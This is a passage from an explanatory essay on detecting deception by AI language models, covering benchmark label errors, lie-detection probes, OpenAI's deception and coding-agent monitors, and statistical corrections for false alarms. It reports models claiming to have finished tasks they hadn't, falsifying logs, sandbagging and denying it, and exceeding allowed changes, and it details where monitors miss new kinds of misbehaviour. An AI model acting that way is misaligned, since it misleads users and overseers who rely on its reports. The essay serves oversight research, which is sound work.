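Other collections seem to have far more errors. One part of Liars' Bench contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous science and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the request looks harmless. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers marked as correct, it disagreed with 13% of them for examples labelled honest and 34% for examples labelled as lies. A faulty answer key doesn't always make the label wrong, since a model can believe the faulty answer and lie by giving a different one. But a model may also change its answer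 because the question is ambiguous, which would explain why disputed answers are more common among the supposed lies. Cooney and colleagues are uncertain how much this affects published results.

### Does the model believe what it denies?

Smith and colleagues doubt that even a careful labeller can reliably pick out strategic deception.

Researchers have compared deception in models with deception in animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector that recognises bluffing might correctly not flag that model, but a test made of such examples would count this as a failure. A detector that learns to recognise only the reflex could do well in the same test and still miss a bluff.

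Another difficulty is that many test sets ask the model to play a character with a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues tried a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which the model plays a guard hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When they asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

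This also affects false positives. Suppose the corrected probe catches role-played lies because it responds to any false statement made in character. It would then also flag such statements in fiction, which people often ask models to write. If one message in 1,000 were a real lie and one in 100 were fiction of this kind, and the probe flagged 73% of that fiction, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 7% to about 4%.

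One alternative is to ignore the model's intentions and look only for statements it believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, training mostly on cases where the conversation or common knowledge shows that the statement is false, so the labels don't require a theory about any particular model. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising because strategic deception usually involves saying something false, but they point out that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs also make these falsehoods hard to identify.

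Cooney and colleagues reply by checking the model's beliefs, using its written reasoning and tasks such as the French translations. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, but worry that a test containing only lies that show in the reasoning can't establish whether a detector works on other lies. Cooney and colleagues concede that checking beliefs to test a lie detector is circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

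Researchers on human deception face a similar choice between labels they can be sure of and realistic lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of software that judges what people say, found that 36 reports, about one in eight, used fully verifiable lies. Studies with unverifiable lies reported accuracies about 5.7 percentage points higher, other things being equal.

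How much the dispute matters in practice depends on what a developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a detector can help auditors decide where to look, from a strong hope, that it can support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general may be good enough for the weak hope. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope.

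A probe's failure to detect a lie can be hard to interpret. When the model that does badly at maths on purpose falsely denied having this goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe barely distinguished its denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 63%. They argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone only asks about it, so the probe may have had little to detect. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This is reasonable evidence, but they looked for it only after the probe had failed, and they didn't examine beliefs as closely in the cases where the probe succeeded.

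## Deception monitoring of real AI traffic

Developers also look for deception in ordinary use, where few users are trying to make the model lie. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the GPT-5 models, describes a monitor run on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor checked the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

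OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. For instance, o3 sometimes said it had completed tasks that it hadn't, or invented past experiences. These are lies if the model knew the claims were false, but some other flagged responses are less clearly deceptive. In one category, the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to, and in many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite. This was the only category in which gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3.

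### Where the 81% precision comes from

OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%. Both figures come from an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations rather than from real traffic, and OpenAI didn't state what share of the dataset was deceptive. The sensitivity might be similar on real traffic, but the precision depends on how common deception is.

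If half of the dataset was deceptive, the formula that links precision to the ROC curve gives a false positive rate of 0.84 × (0.19 ÷ 0.81), or about 20%. The false positive rate on real traffic must have been far lower, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. So either the honest conversations in the dataset were much harder to judge than ordinary ones, or less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive.

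The precision also can't have been 81% for both models if the monitor had the same error rates on each:

| If 81% of flags were right for | Implied false positive rate | Correct flags, o3 | Correct flags, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96% | 81% | 55% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.41% | 92% | 81% |

When a model deceives less often, the same monitor's flags become less reliable, because they include fewer real cases but about as many false alarms.

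Readers can easily miss that the 81% and 84% come from an internal dataset. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), a think tank's commentary on the system card, reports them directly after the two flag rates without mentioning the dataset. It also presents the flag rates as the share of responses with deceptive reasoning, but estimating that share would require correcting the flag rates for the monitor's errors.

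### Deception in tests and in ordinary use

Tests built to provoke deception produce much higher rates. OpenAI gave both models coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome, questions that required web browsing when the browser was broken, and questions about images it had removed.

| Setting | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
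| Missing images | 9% | 87% |
| Representative conversations (share flagged) | 2.1% | 4.8% |

In tests, gpt-5-thinking deceived 4 to 8 times as often as it was flagged for deception in ordinary use. For o3, the ratio was between 10 and 18. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the deception rate in tests fell by a factor of 3 to 10, but the flag rate in ordinary use fell only by a factor of 2.3. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on situations like those in the tests, including disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. Another is that false alarms probably make up part of both models' flag rates, which hides some of the improvement.

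Newer models also deceive at high rates in some tests. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models software engineering requests that were impossible or contradictory, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. An answer counted as deceptive only if the model recognised the problem and still presented the goal as achievable. If the model missed the problem, the answer counted as a hallucination or a lack of ability. With no reward or pressure in the request, 49.88% of answers were deceptive. The other main figure, 64.29%, covers requests to help the user mislead someone else, which a model can fulfil without lying to the user.

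The measured rate of deception depends heavily on how researchers design the test. In *Confidently Deceptive*, a monitor checked three models that had not been told to say anything false. It flagged 11% to 57% of their responses on one benchmark, 8% to 27% on another and at most 1% on a third. The wording of a goal can also matter. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs when given a mildly worded goal, and substantially more often when told that nothing else mattered.

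The table shows what these differences would do to a monitor that always catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses.

| Setting | Share of responses that are lies | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, impossible requests | 50% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking, impossible coding tasks | 17% | 94% |
| gpt-5-thinking, missing images | 9% | 89% |
| Ordinary use, if the 2.1% flag rate were the true rate | 2.1% | 63% |
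| Ordinary use, if lies are rarer | 0.1% | 7% |

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI now estimates how a model will behave in ordinary use before releasing it. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations between users and the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled these replies for several kinds of deception. OpenAI uses the results mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last one.

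In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and disallowed content. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

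The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2 after release. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

These rates come from automated graders, so they include the graders' mistakes. But a grader that flags 35.2 replies per 100,000 can't have a false positive rate much above 0.035% on that traffic, even if all its flags are wrong.

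Because of the sample's size, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, so deception could be more or less common in the traffic as a whole than in the sample.

Comparing two models by their flag rates can also be misleading. Williams and colleagues found that the rates often varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. Removing identifying details may also cause false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a higher estimated rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but the company suspects that removing these details produced false positives and affected the two models differently.

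### A false positive rate measured on real traffic

Researchers can rarely measure a deception monitor's false positive rate on real traffic, because they don't know which responses are honest. Williams and colleagues had ground truth for a different question, whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. When they asked GPT-5.2 to judge this, it labeled 5.38% of 300,000 real conversations as tests, which is about 16,000 false positives.

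GPT-5.2 correctly identified transcripts from actual tests at least 98.9% of the time. If tests and real conversations were equally common, about 95% of its "test" verdicts would be right. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, fewer than 2% of those verdicts would be right.

Many of the mistakes occurred when users were informally testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which look like exam questions. A test using only other kinds of everyday requests would have missed many of these mistakes.

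### OpenAI's own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the agents that write code for its employees. In 2026 the company said it was monitoring 99.9% of this traffic and sending the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. It had found no real examples of sabotage or scheming by then. The monitor is meant to detect misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers intended, so many of its flags don't concern lies.

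Before deploying GPT-5.5 widely inside the company, OpenAI replayed the final part of old coding sessions with the new model and had a monitor rate the severity of the result from 0 to 4. For both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, 0.01% of cases reached level 3, and none reached level 4. Some behaviors became more common with GPT-5.5, including treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on what it could change, and acting when the user had only asked a question.

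A similar study by Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of that size would produce 12 cases at level 3. A person could read all 12, so it would hardly matter if most were false alarms. OpenAI's reviewers concentrate on levels 3 and 4.

The monitor's miss rate is harder to estimate. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that staff had rated level 3, and it rated them level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time. Repeating the runs measures the monitor's consistency but doesn't enlarge the sample, and a monitor that caught all 21 could still be missing as many as 13% of such cases. If staff found the transcripts by following up an earlier monitor's flags, the sample would also leave out whatever that monitor missed, much as polygraph field studies leave out liars who pass and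 never confess.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by deleting the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Reviewers who read only levels 3 and 4 would therefore miss most cases of a new kind of misbehaviour. They could catch nearly all of them by also reading level 2, but would have many more transcripts to read.

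OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This doesn't necessarily mean Astra misbehaved half as often. Suppose Sol received 100 flags, 50 of them false, and Astra received the same 50 false flags and no others. Real cases would then have fallen to zero, although the number of flags only halved. If the flags were as rare as level 3 cases were for GPT-5.5, however, each model would have received only a handful, and the difference could be due to chance.

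OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever the model can use tools, including when outside customers use it, at what the company calls a "significant compute cost". Inside the company, the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

### A million outputs

When a monitor checks every output, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a million outputs include 1,000 lies, and the monitor catches 80% of the lies and flags 1% of the honest outputs. It raises 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of the alarms are correct.

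Long tasks make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues note that an agent can call its tools hundreds of times in one task. If a monitor checks each step separately, has a false positive rate of f per step and makes its errors independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in n honest steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and 100 steps, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| False positive rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
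|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A flag on a whole transcript is then only weak evidence of a lie. If an agent lies in one of its 100 steps, the monitor has an 80% chance of catching that step and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each of the other 99, so it flags the transcript 93% of the time. It also flags 63% of honest transcripts of the same length. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the transcript contains a lie by only about 1.5, whereas a flag on a single step multiplies the odds that the step is a lie by 80.

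Errors within a real transcript are unlikely to be independent. An unusual but honest task that triggers a false alarm at one step may trigger another at the next. In the extreme case, 1% of honest transcripts trigger an alarm at every step and the rest never do. This produces the same average number of false alarms as independent errors would, one per 100 steps, but a reviewer who opens each flagged transcript once would have to read only one of every 100 honest transcripts instead of 63.

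An operator could also wait for several alarms before flagging a transcript. If errors are independent, only about 2% of honest 100-step transcripts have four or more alarms. But this rule would miss nearly every agent that lies only once. An operator who wants to react to a single alarm and still keep false alarms at 1% of honest transcripts needs a false positive rate of about 0.01% per step.

### When a false alarm costs two minutes

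False alarms from such a monitor are arguably much less harmful than a polygraph's. A failed polygraph test can leave an employee under suspicion for years, while a false alarm about a chatbot's answer may take a reviewer two minutes to check. The table shows how much reviewers must read to find one lie, assuming the monitor has the same error rates as before and reviewers recognise every lie they read.

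| Lies | Reviews per lie found | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.5 | 27 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,251 | 42 hours |

It is well worth spending 27 minutes to find a lie that could mislead a customer about a medicine. Even 42 hours could be worthwhile if the lie conceals sabotage, but probably not if it concerns a missing citation.

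A company with a fixed budget has to decide which outputs to review. One reviewer who works 36 hours a week can do 1,080 two-minute reviews. If the company produces a million outputs a week and one in 1,000 is a lie, the number of lies found depends on how the reviewer chooses what to read:

| What the reviewer reads | Lies found in 1,080 reviews |
|---|---|
| Random outputs | about 1.1 |
| Random flags | 80 |
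| The outputs with the highest scores | about 470 |

The last figure is uncertain because it assumes bell curves of equal width, but the advantage over randomly chosen flags would still be substantial if the true figure were half as large. Even when 93% of a monitor's alarms are false, a reviewer who reads the flagged cases can find about 74 times as much deception as one who reads the same amount at random, or several hundred times as much by starting with the highest scores.

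Some false alarms are also worth reading. In one set of tests of GPT-5.4, OpenAI staff manually checked a monitor's apparent mistakes and found that it had often flagged behaviour that was suspicious in a broad sense but wasn't the specific failure the test counted. In a few cases, the monitor had simply been wrong.

This defence is stronger when the purpose is to learn what kinds of lies a model tells, since a few hundred examples may be enough, than when it is to catch every lie. At 100 million outputs a week, there would be 100,000 lies, and one reviewer could find at most about 1% of them even if every flag were right. Reading all the flags would take nearly 1,000 reviewers. Two minutes per flag may also be too little for agent transcripts. If a reviewer needs an hour to understand a long coding transcript, 10,790 flags would take one person about six years.

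### When false alarms are expensive

False alarms are much more disruptive if each one stops the agent's work. Suppose 10,000 honest tasks have 100 steps each, the monitor flags 1% of honest steps independently, and an agent has to wait half an hour for a reviewer after its first alarm. About 6,300 tasks would stop at least once, adding more than 3,000 hours of delay in total. At a false positive rate of 0.01% per step, about 100 tasks would stop, adding 50 hours. A company could therefore use the monitor with the 1% rate to choose transcripts for later reading, but using it to block work as it happens would cause too much delay.

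Reviewers may also become less careful. With one lie in 1,000, they would dismiss an average of 12 or 13 false alarms for each real lie. Landy found that people become more likely to answer "no signal" when signals are rare, which suggests that reviewers would start to dismiss some of the lies too. If they missed half, the company would catch 400 lies instead of 800 and spend 54 minutes of review for each one caught. The monitor's measured sensitivity would still be 80%, so the company would notice the loss only if it also tested the reviewers, perhaps by adding known lies to their queue.

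False alarms also threaten users' privacy. When a monitor wrongly flags a chatbot's answer, a stranger may read an honest user's conversation about an illness or a divorce. If the chatbot lies in one conversation in 1,000 and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers would open 9,990 conversations per million in which the chatbot hadn't lied.

Using the flags to train the model could cause the most serious damage. If a developer penalised every flagged output in the example, 93% of the penalties would fall on honest outputs, and the model would learn to avoid whatever had confused the monitor. In many of the cases of missing citations in GPT-5's traffic, the model had no relevant source, so omitting the citation was honest. Penalising the omission would encourage the model to invent a citation.

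## Estimating how common lying is with an imperfect detector

The share of responses that a monitor flags differs from the share that are deceptive, unless the number of lies it misses happens to equal the number of honest responses it wrongly flags. When lies are rare, false alarms usually outnumber missed lies, so the flag rate is too high. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses will flag 10.8% of responses when only 1% are lies.

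Someone who knows both of a detector's error rates can estimate the base rate without knowing which flags are right. Rogan and Gladen explained how in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper about medical screening, and epidemiologists still use their correction.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and q the flag rate. The flags consist of lies caught and truths wrongly flagged:

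q = p × s + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (s − f)

If nobody lies, the flag rate is f, and if everybody lies, it is s. The base rate is how far the flag rate has moved from one to the other:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the 90% detector, this gives (10.8 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 1%. If s equals f, the detector does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero, so the flag rate can't be used to estimate how common lying is.

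*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the formula to HIV. In an East African health study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. Other researchers had checked the test against a laboratory method and found that it detected 208 of 221 infections (94.1% sensitivity) and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people (a 3.1% false positive rate). With these rates, the formula lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

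The uncertainty in such an estimate comes from three samples, namely the n cases screened, the m known lies used to measure the sensitivity, and the r known truths used to measure the false positive rate:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] ÷ (s − f)²

In the HIV example, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate of 2.4%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the last term, because only 32 uninfected people took part in the check. Testing another 10,000 women would barely improve the estimate.

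The false positive term dominates whenever lies are rare, because it is multiplied by nearly 1, while the sensitivity term is multiplied by p², which is one in a million if one case in 1,000 is a lie. A screener can therefore use a rough estimate of the sensitivity but needs a very accurate false positive rate.

Recent work with model judges often has far too few honest cases to estimate the false positive rate precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, and corrected the results with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The model had wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty, but they assume that the error rates were the same for all the pairs.

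A weak detector magnifies errors in the formula's inputs, because the formula divides by s − f. For Bond and DePaulo's human judges, that difference is only about nine percentage points. If 10% of statements were lies, an error of one point in the value used for the judges' false positive rate would move the estimate by about ten points.

### Estimates below zero

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, but its operator knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%. The table shows how common the operator would estimate lying to be.

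| Assumed false positive rate | Estimate if 10% are lies | Estimate if 0.1% are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.2% | 0.35% |
| 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.2% | 9.8% | −0.15% |

Uncertainty about the false positive rate hardly matters when lies are common, but when they are rare, the operator can't tell whether the monitor's traffic contains no lies or three times the true number. This is so even though the operator knows the false positive rate fairly well. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 responses known to be honest.

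A negative share of lies is impossible, so an estimate of −0.15% means that either chance made the flag rate unusually low or the assumed false positive rate is too high. Edwards and colleagues recommend discarding combinations of error rates that could not have produced the observed flag rate. Here the flag rate is 1.08%, so, chance aside, the false positive rate can't be 1.2%.

Replacing negative estimates with zero biases their average upward, although it does no harm in a single report. If an operator makes a weekly estimate for a model that never lies, about half of the estimates will be above zero by chance. Rounding the other half up to zero makes the yearly average positive.

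### What share of GPT-5's responses were deceptive?

OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. In testing, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall. How to correct the 2.1% figure depends on which of those results hold on real traffic.

If both do, 81% of the flags are right and they include 84% of the deceptive responses, so the deceptive share is

2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

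The flag rate then happens to be nearly right, because the monitor misses about as many deceptive responses as it wrongly flags.

Suppose instead that the 81% was right for o3, at its flag rate of 4.8%, and that the monitor's error rates are the same for both models. The false positive rate is then 0.96%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

(2.1 − 0.96) ÷ (84 − 0.96) ≈ 1.4%

On this assumption, the detector's precision is only about 55% for gpt-5-thinking, and deception fell by a factor of 3.4 from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. If precision had stayed at 81%, the factor would be 2.3.

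The system card supports neither assumption, because both figures come from an internal dataset whose composition is not stated. If half of that dataset was deceptive and the detector had the same error rates on gpt-5-thinking's responses, the formula would give a deceptive share of −27%, which is impossible. If we assume only that the sensitivity is 84%, the deceptive share could be anything from zero, if every flag was wrong, to 2.5%, if every flag was right.

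Error rates are generally more likely than precision to carry over from a labelled test to the population, because precision changes with the base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains correct when the base rate differs between the two, if the error rates are the same. Methods that apply the test's precision to the population become biased when the base rate differs.

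That proviso can fail badly when one judge assesses two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a Mistral model mark two other models' biology answers, without assuming that it was equally good at marking both. The gap between its sensitivity and its false positive rate was 38 percentage points on Qwen 2.5's answers but only nine, which could have been due to chance, on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using one model's error rates for both led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, although this requires some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

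A much smaller difference would matter for gpt-5-thinking. If its honest reasoning set off the monitor 1.5% of the time instead of 0.96%, the estimate would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%.

Corrections matter less when deception is common. *Confidently Deceptive* reports its monitor's flag rates as deception rates, without correcting them. The monitor had an F1 score of 0.916 against human annotators. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low, so both must be at least about 84%. On a similar mix of responses, the flag rate should then be within about a fifth of the true rate. This makes a reported rate of 47% a reasonable approximation, but a reported rate of 1%, which the paper gives for one model on a benchmark with almost no deception, could consist entirely of false alarms.

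### Checking what the detector passed

An operator who can't trust error rates measured elsewhere can label some real traffic. Labeling only the flagged cases gives the monitor's precision but not the number of lies it missed, so the operator also has to label a random sample of unflagged cases.

Suppose the monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate checks a million outputs, of which 1,000 are lies. It flags 10,790 and passes 989,210. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged outputs and 4,000 unflagged ones. Each output they read also represents a share of the unread outputs in its group, so its weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, which is about 10.8 for a flagged output and 247 for an unflagged one.

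The reviewers should find about 74 lies among the flagged outputs, which represent 800 lies in the traffic. What they find among the unflagged ones is largely luck:

| Lies found among 4,000 unflagged outputs | Estimated base rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 62% |

None of these results would be surprising, since the expected number is 0.8. Still, the range of 0.08% to 0.13% is far narrower than the Rogan-Gladen formula's −0.15% to 0.35%, and it doesn't rely on anyone else's error rates.

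The estimate depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly call 0.74% of honest outputs lies, the error rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated for their training labels, they will mislabel about 30 of the 4,000 unflagged outputs. Each of these errors has a weight of 247, so together they add more than 7,000 nonexistent lies and raise the estimated base rate to over 0.8%. Someone should therefore recheck every apparent lie, which is feasible when there are only about 100.

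Doctors call the error from checking mainly positive cases verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
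| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The last column uses a method proposed by Begg and Greenes to scale each row up to its full size. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The estimated share of patients with cancer also falls, from 48% of those who had a biopsy to 23% of all patients.

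Researchers often overlook this bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 diagnostic studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

The correction is unreliable when checks find few missed cases, as they normally do in screening. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom received the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study that gave the definitive test to all of about 100 patients would have been just as precise.

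Begg and Greenes's method also assumes that, among people with the same test result, the chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether they have the condition. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests and only one of them had a biopsy. His result would have to represent the other 220, but he had the biopsy because separate software had spotted a lesion. Day and colleagues repeat the advice to check a random share of the people who test negative.

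Polygraph field studies that rely on confessions violate the assumption more seriously, and scaling up the settled cases can't fix that. An operator who reviews a random sample of a model's outputs avoids this problem.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer family of methods combines a small random sample that people have labelled with a model's verdicts on everything. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the labelled sample to measure how far the model's errors distort the overall figure, then removes the distortion:

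base rate = flag rate in all traffic + (share of lies in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose a monitor flags 2.1% of all traffic. In a random sample, it flags 2.3%, but human reviewers find that 1.3% of the sample are lies. The monitor overcounts by one percentage point in the sample, and subtracting that from 2.1% gives an estimate of 1.1% for all traffic. This method doesn't require knowing the monitor's sensitivity or false positive rate, and the estimate is unbiased even if the monitor is very inaccurate.

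It may not be precise, though. *PPI++* (2023) points out that when the predictions are poor, the original method can do worse than the labels alone. It adds a number λ that controls how much weight the predictions get:

base rate = share of lies in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the monitor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so a researcher can choose the value that gives the least uncertainty.

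Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction. They proved that prediction-powered inference has the lower variance in large samples if the labelled cases are a random sample of the population. This is compatible with the view of Lee and colleagues, who prefer Rogan-Gladen when the labelled cases come from a population with a different base rate. Labels from a laboratory test where half the statements are lies can't be used for prediction-powered inference on real traffic.

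The table shows how many outputs people would have to label for the same monitor, based on the formulas in these papers. The calculation assumes that the monitor has screened practically unlimited traffic and that labelled outputs come from that traffic at random. The last row uses the weighting method, with the best split between flagged and unflagged outputs.

| Method | Labels needed, 17% lies, margin of ±2 points | Labels needed, 0.1% lies, margin of ±0.05 points |
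|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 570 | 258,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 420 | 162,000 |
| Labels alone, ignoring the monitor | 1,400 | 16,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 400 | 15,000 |
| Flagged and unflagged sampled separately | 400 | 4,600 |

When 17% of cases are lies, the rate at which gpt-5-thinking deceived in impossible coding tasks, every method that uses the monitor needs less than half as many labels as ignoring it. When 0.1% are lies, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs 16 times as many labels as ignoring the monitor. At that rate only 7% of the monitor's flags are right, but the original form of prediction-powered inference counts each flag as a full lie and then subtracts all the false ones. The best weight, λ, is about 0.07, which in effect counts each flag as 7% of a lie. With that weight, using the monitor no longer increases the number of labels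 needed, but it saves only about 6% of them.

Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately helps much more, because the operator can read a larger share of the flagged outputs, where the lies are concentrated. The figure of 4,600 is optimistic because it relies on a bell-curve approximation, and reviewers would expect to find less than one lie among the unflagged outputs they read.

By Lee and colleagues' formula, even a judge that is right about 90% of lies and 90% of truths improves on an estimate from labels alone only if the base rate of lying is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human votes alone, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

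*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such studies. It warns that researchers who treat a model's predictions as true labels will collect too few real labels.

### Measuring lies without identifying liars

Researchers who study lying in people can design an experiment so that they know the false positive rate exactly. In a die-roll experiment, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and is paid according to the report. The project site *Preferences for Truth-telling* explains that nobody can tell whether an individual report is true. But a fair die lands on each number one time in six on average, so any excess of well-paid numbers must come from lying or luck.

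We can treat a report of the best-paid number as a flag. Honest people raise it one time in six, and people who always claim the maximum raise it every time. If 35% of participants report that number, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

(35 − 16.7) ÷ (100 − 16.7) ≈ 22%

*Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Heusi's early version of the best-known study, gives this as the highest possible share of complete liars. The true share may be lower because people who lie only sometimes can also add to the excess.

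The share of participants who report the worst-paid number can be used to estimate how many are honest. If nobody lies to earn less, only honest people who rolled that number will report it, and they are a sixth of all honest people. If 6.5% of participants reported it, that would imply that 39% were honest. *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) puts the honest share at 39% and the share who lied as much as possible at about 20%. Many of the rest lied but didn't claim the best-paid number.

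A later experiment checked this kind of result against what people actually rolled. According to Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty*, Pascual-Ezama and colleagues had 172 volunteers roll a virtual die on a website that secretly recorded the rolls. They found that 60% were less than fully honest, almost the same as the 61% implied by the earlier study. The close match is encouraging, though partly luck, because the participants were different people.

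These rates can't be used as the base rate for job applicants or employees, because they describe people who could make a little money by lying with no chance of getting caught. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments on dishonesty, including die rolls and coin flips, because earlier findings about when people behave dishonestly were unclear and sometimes contradictory.

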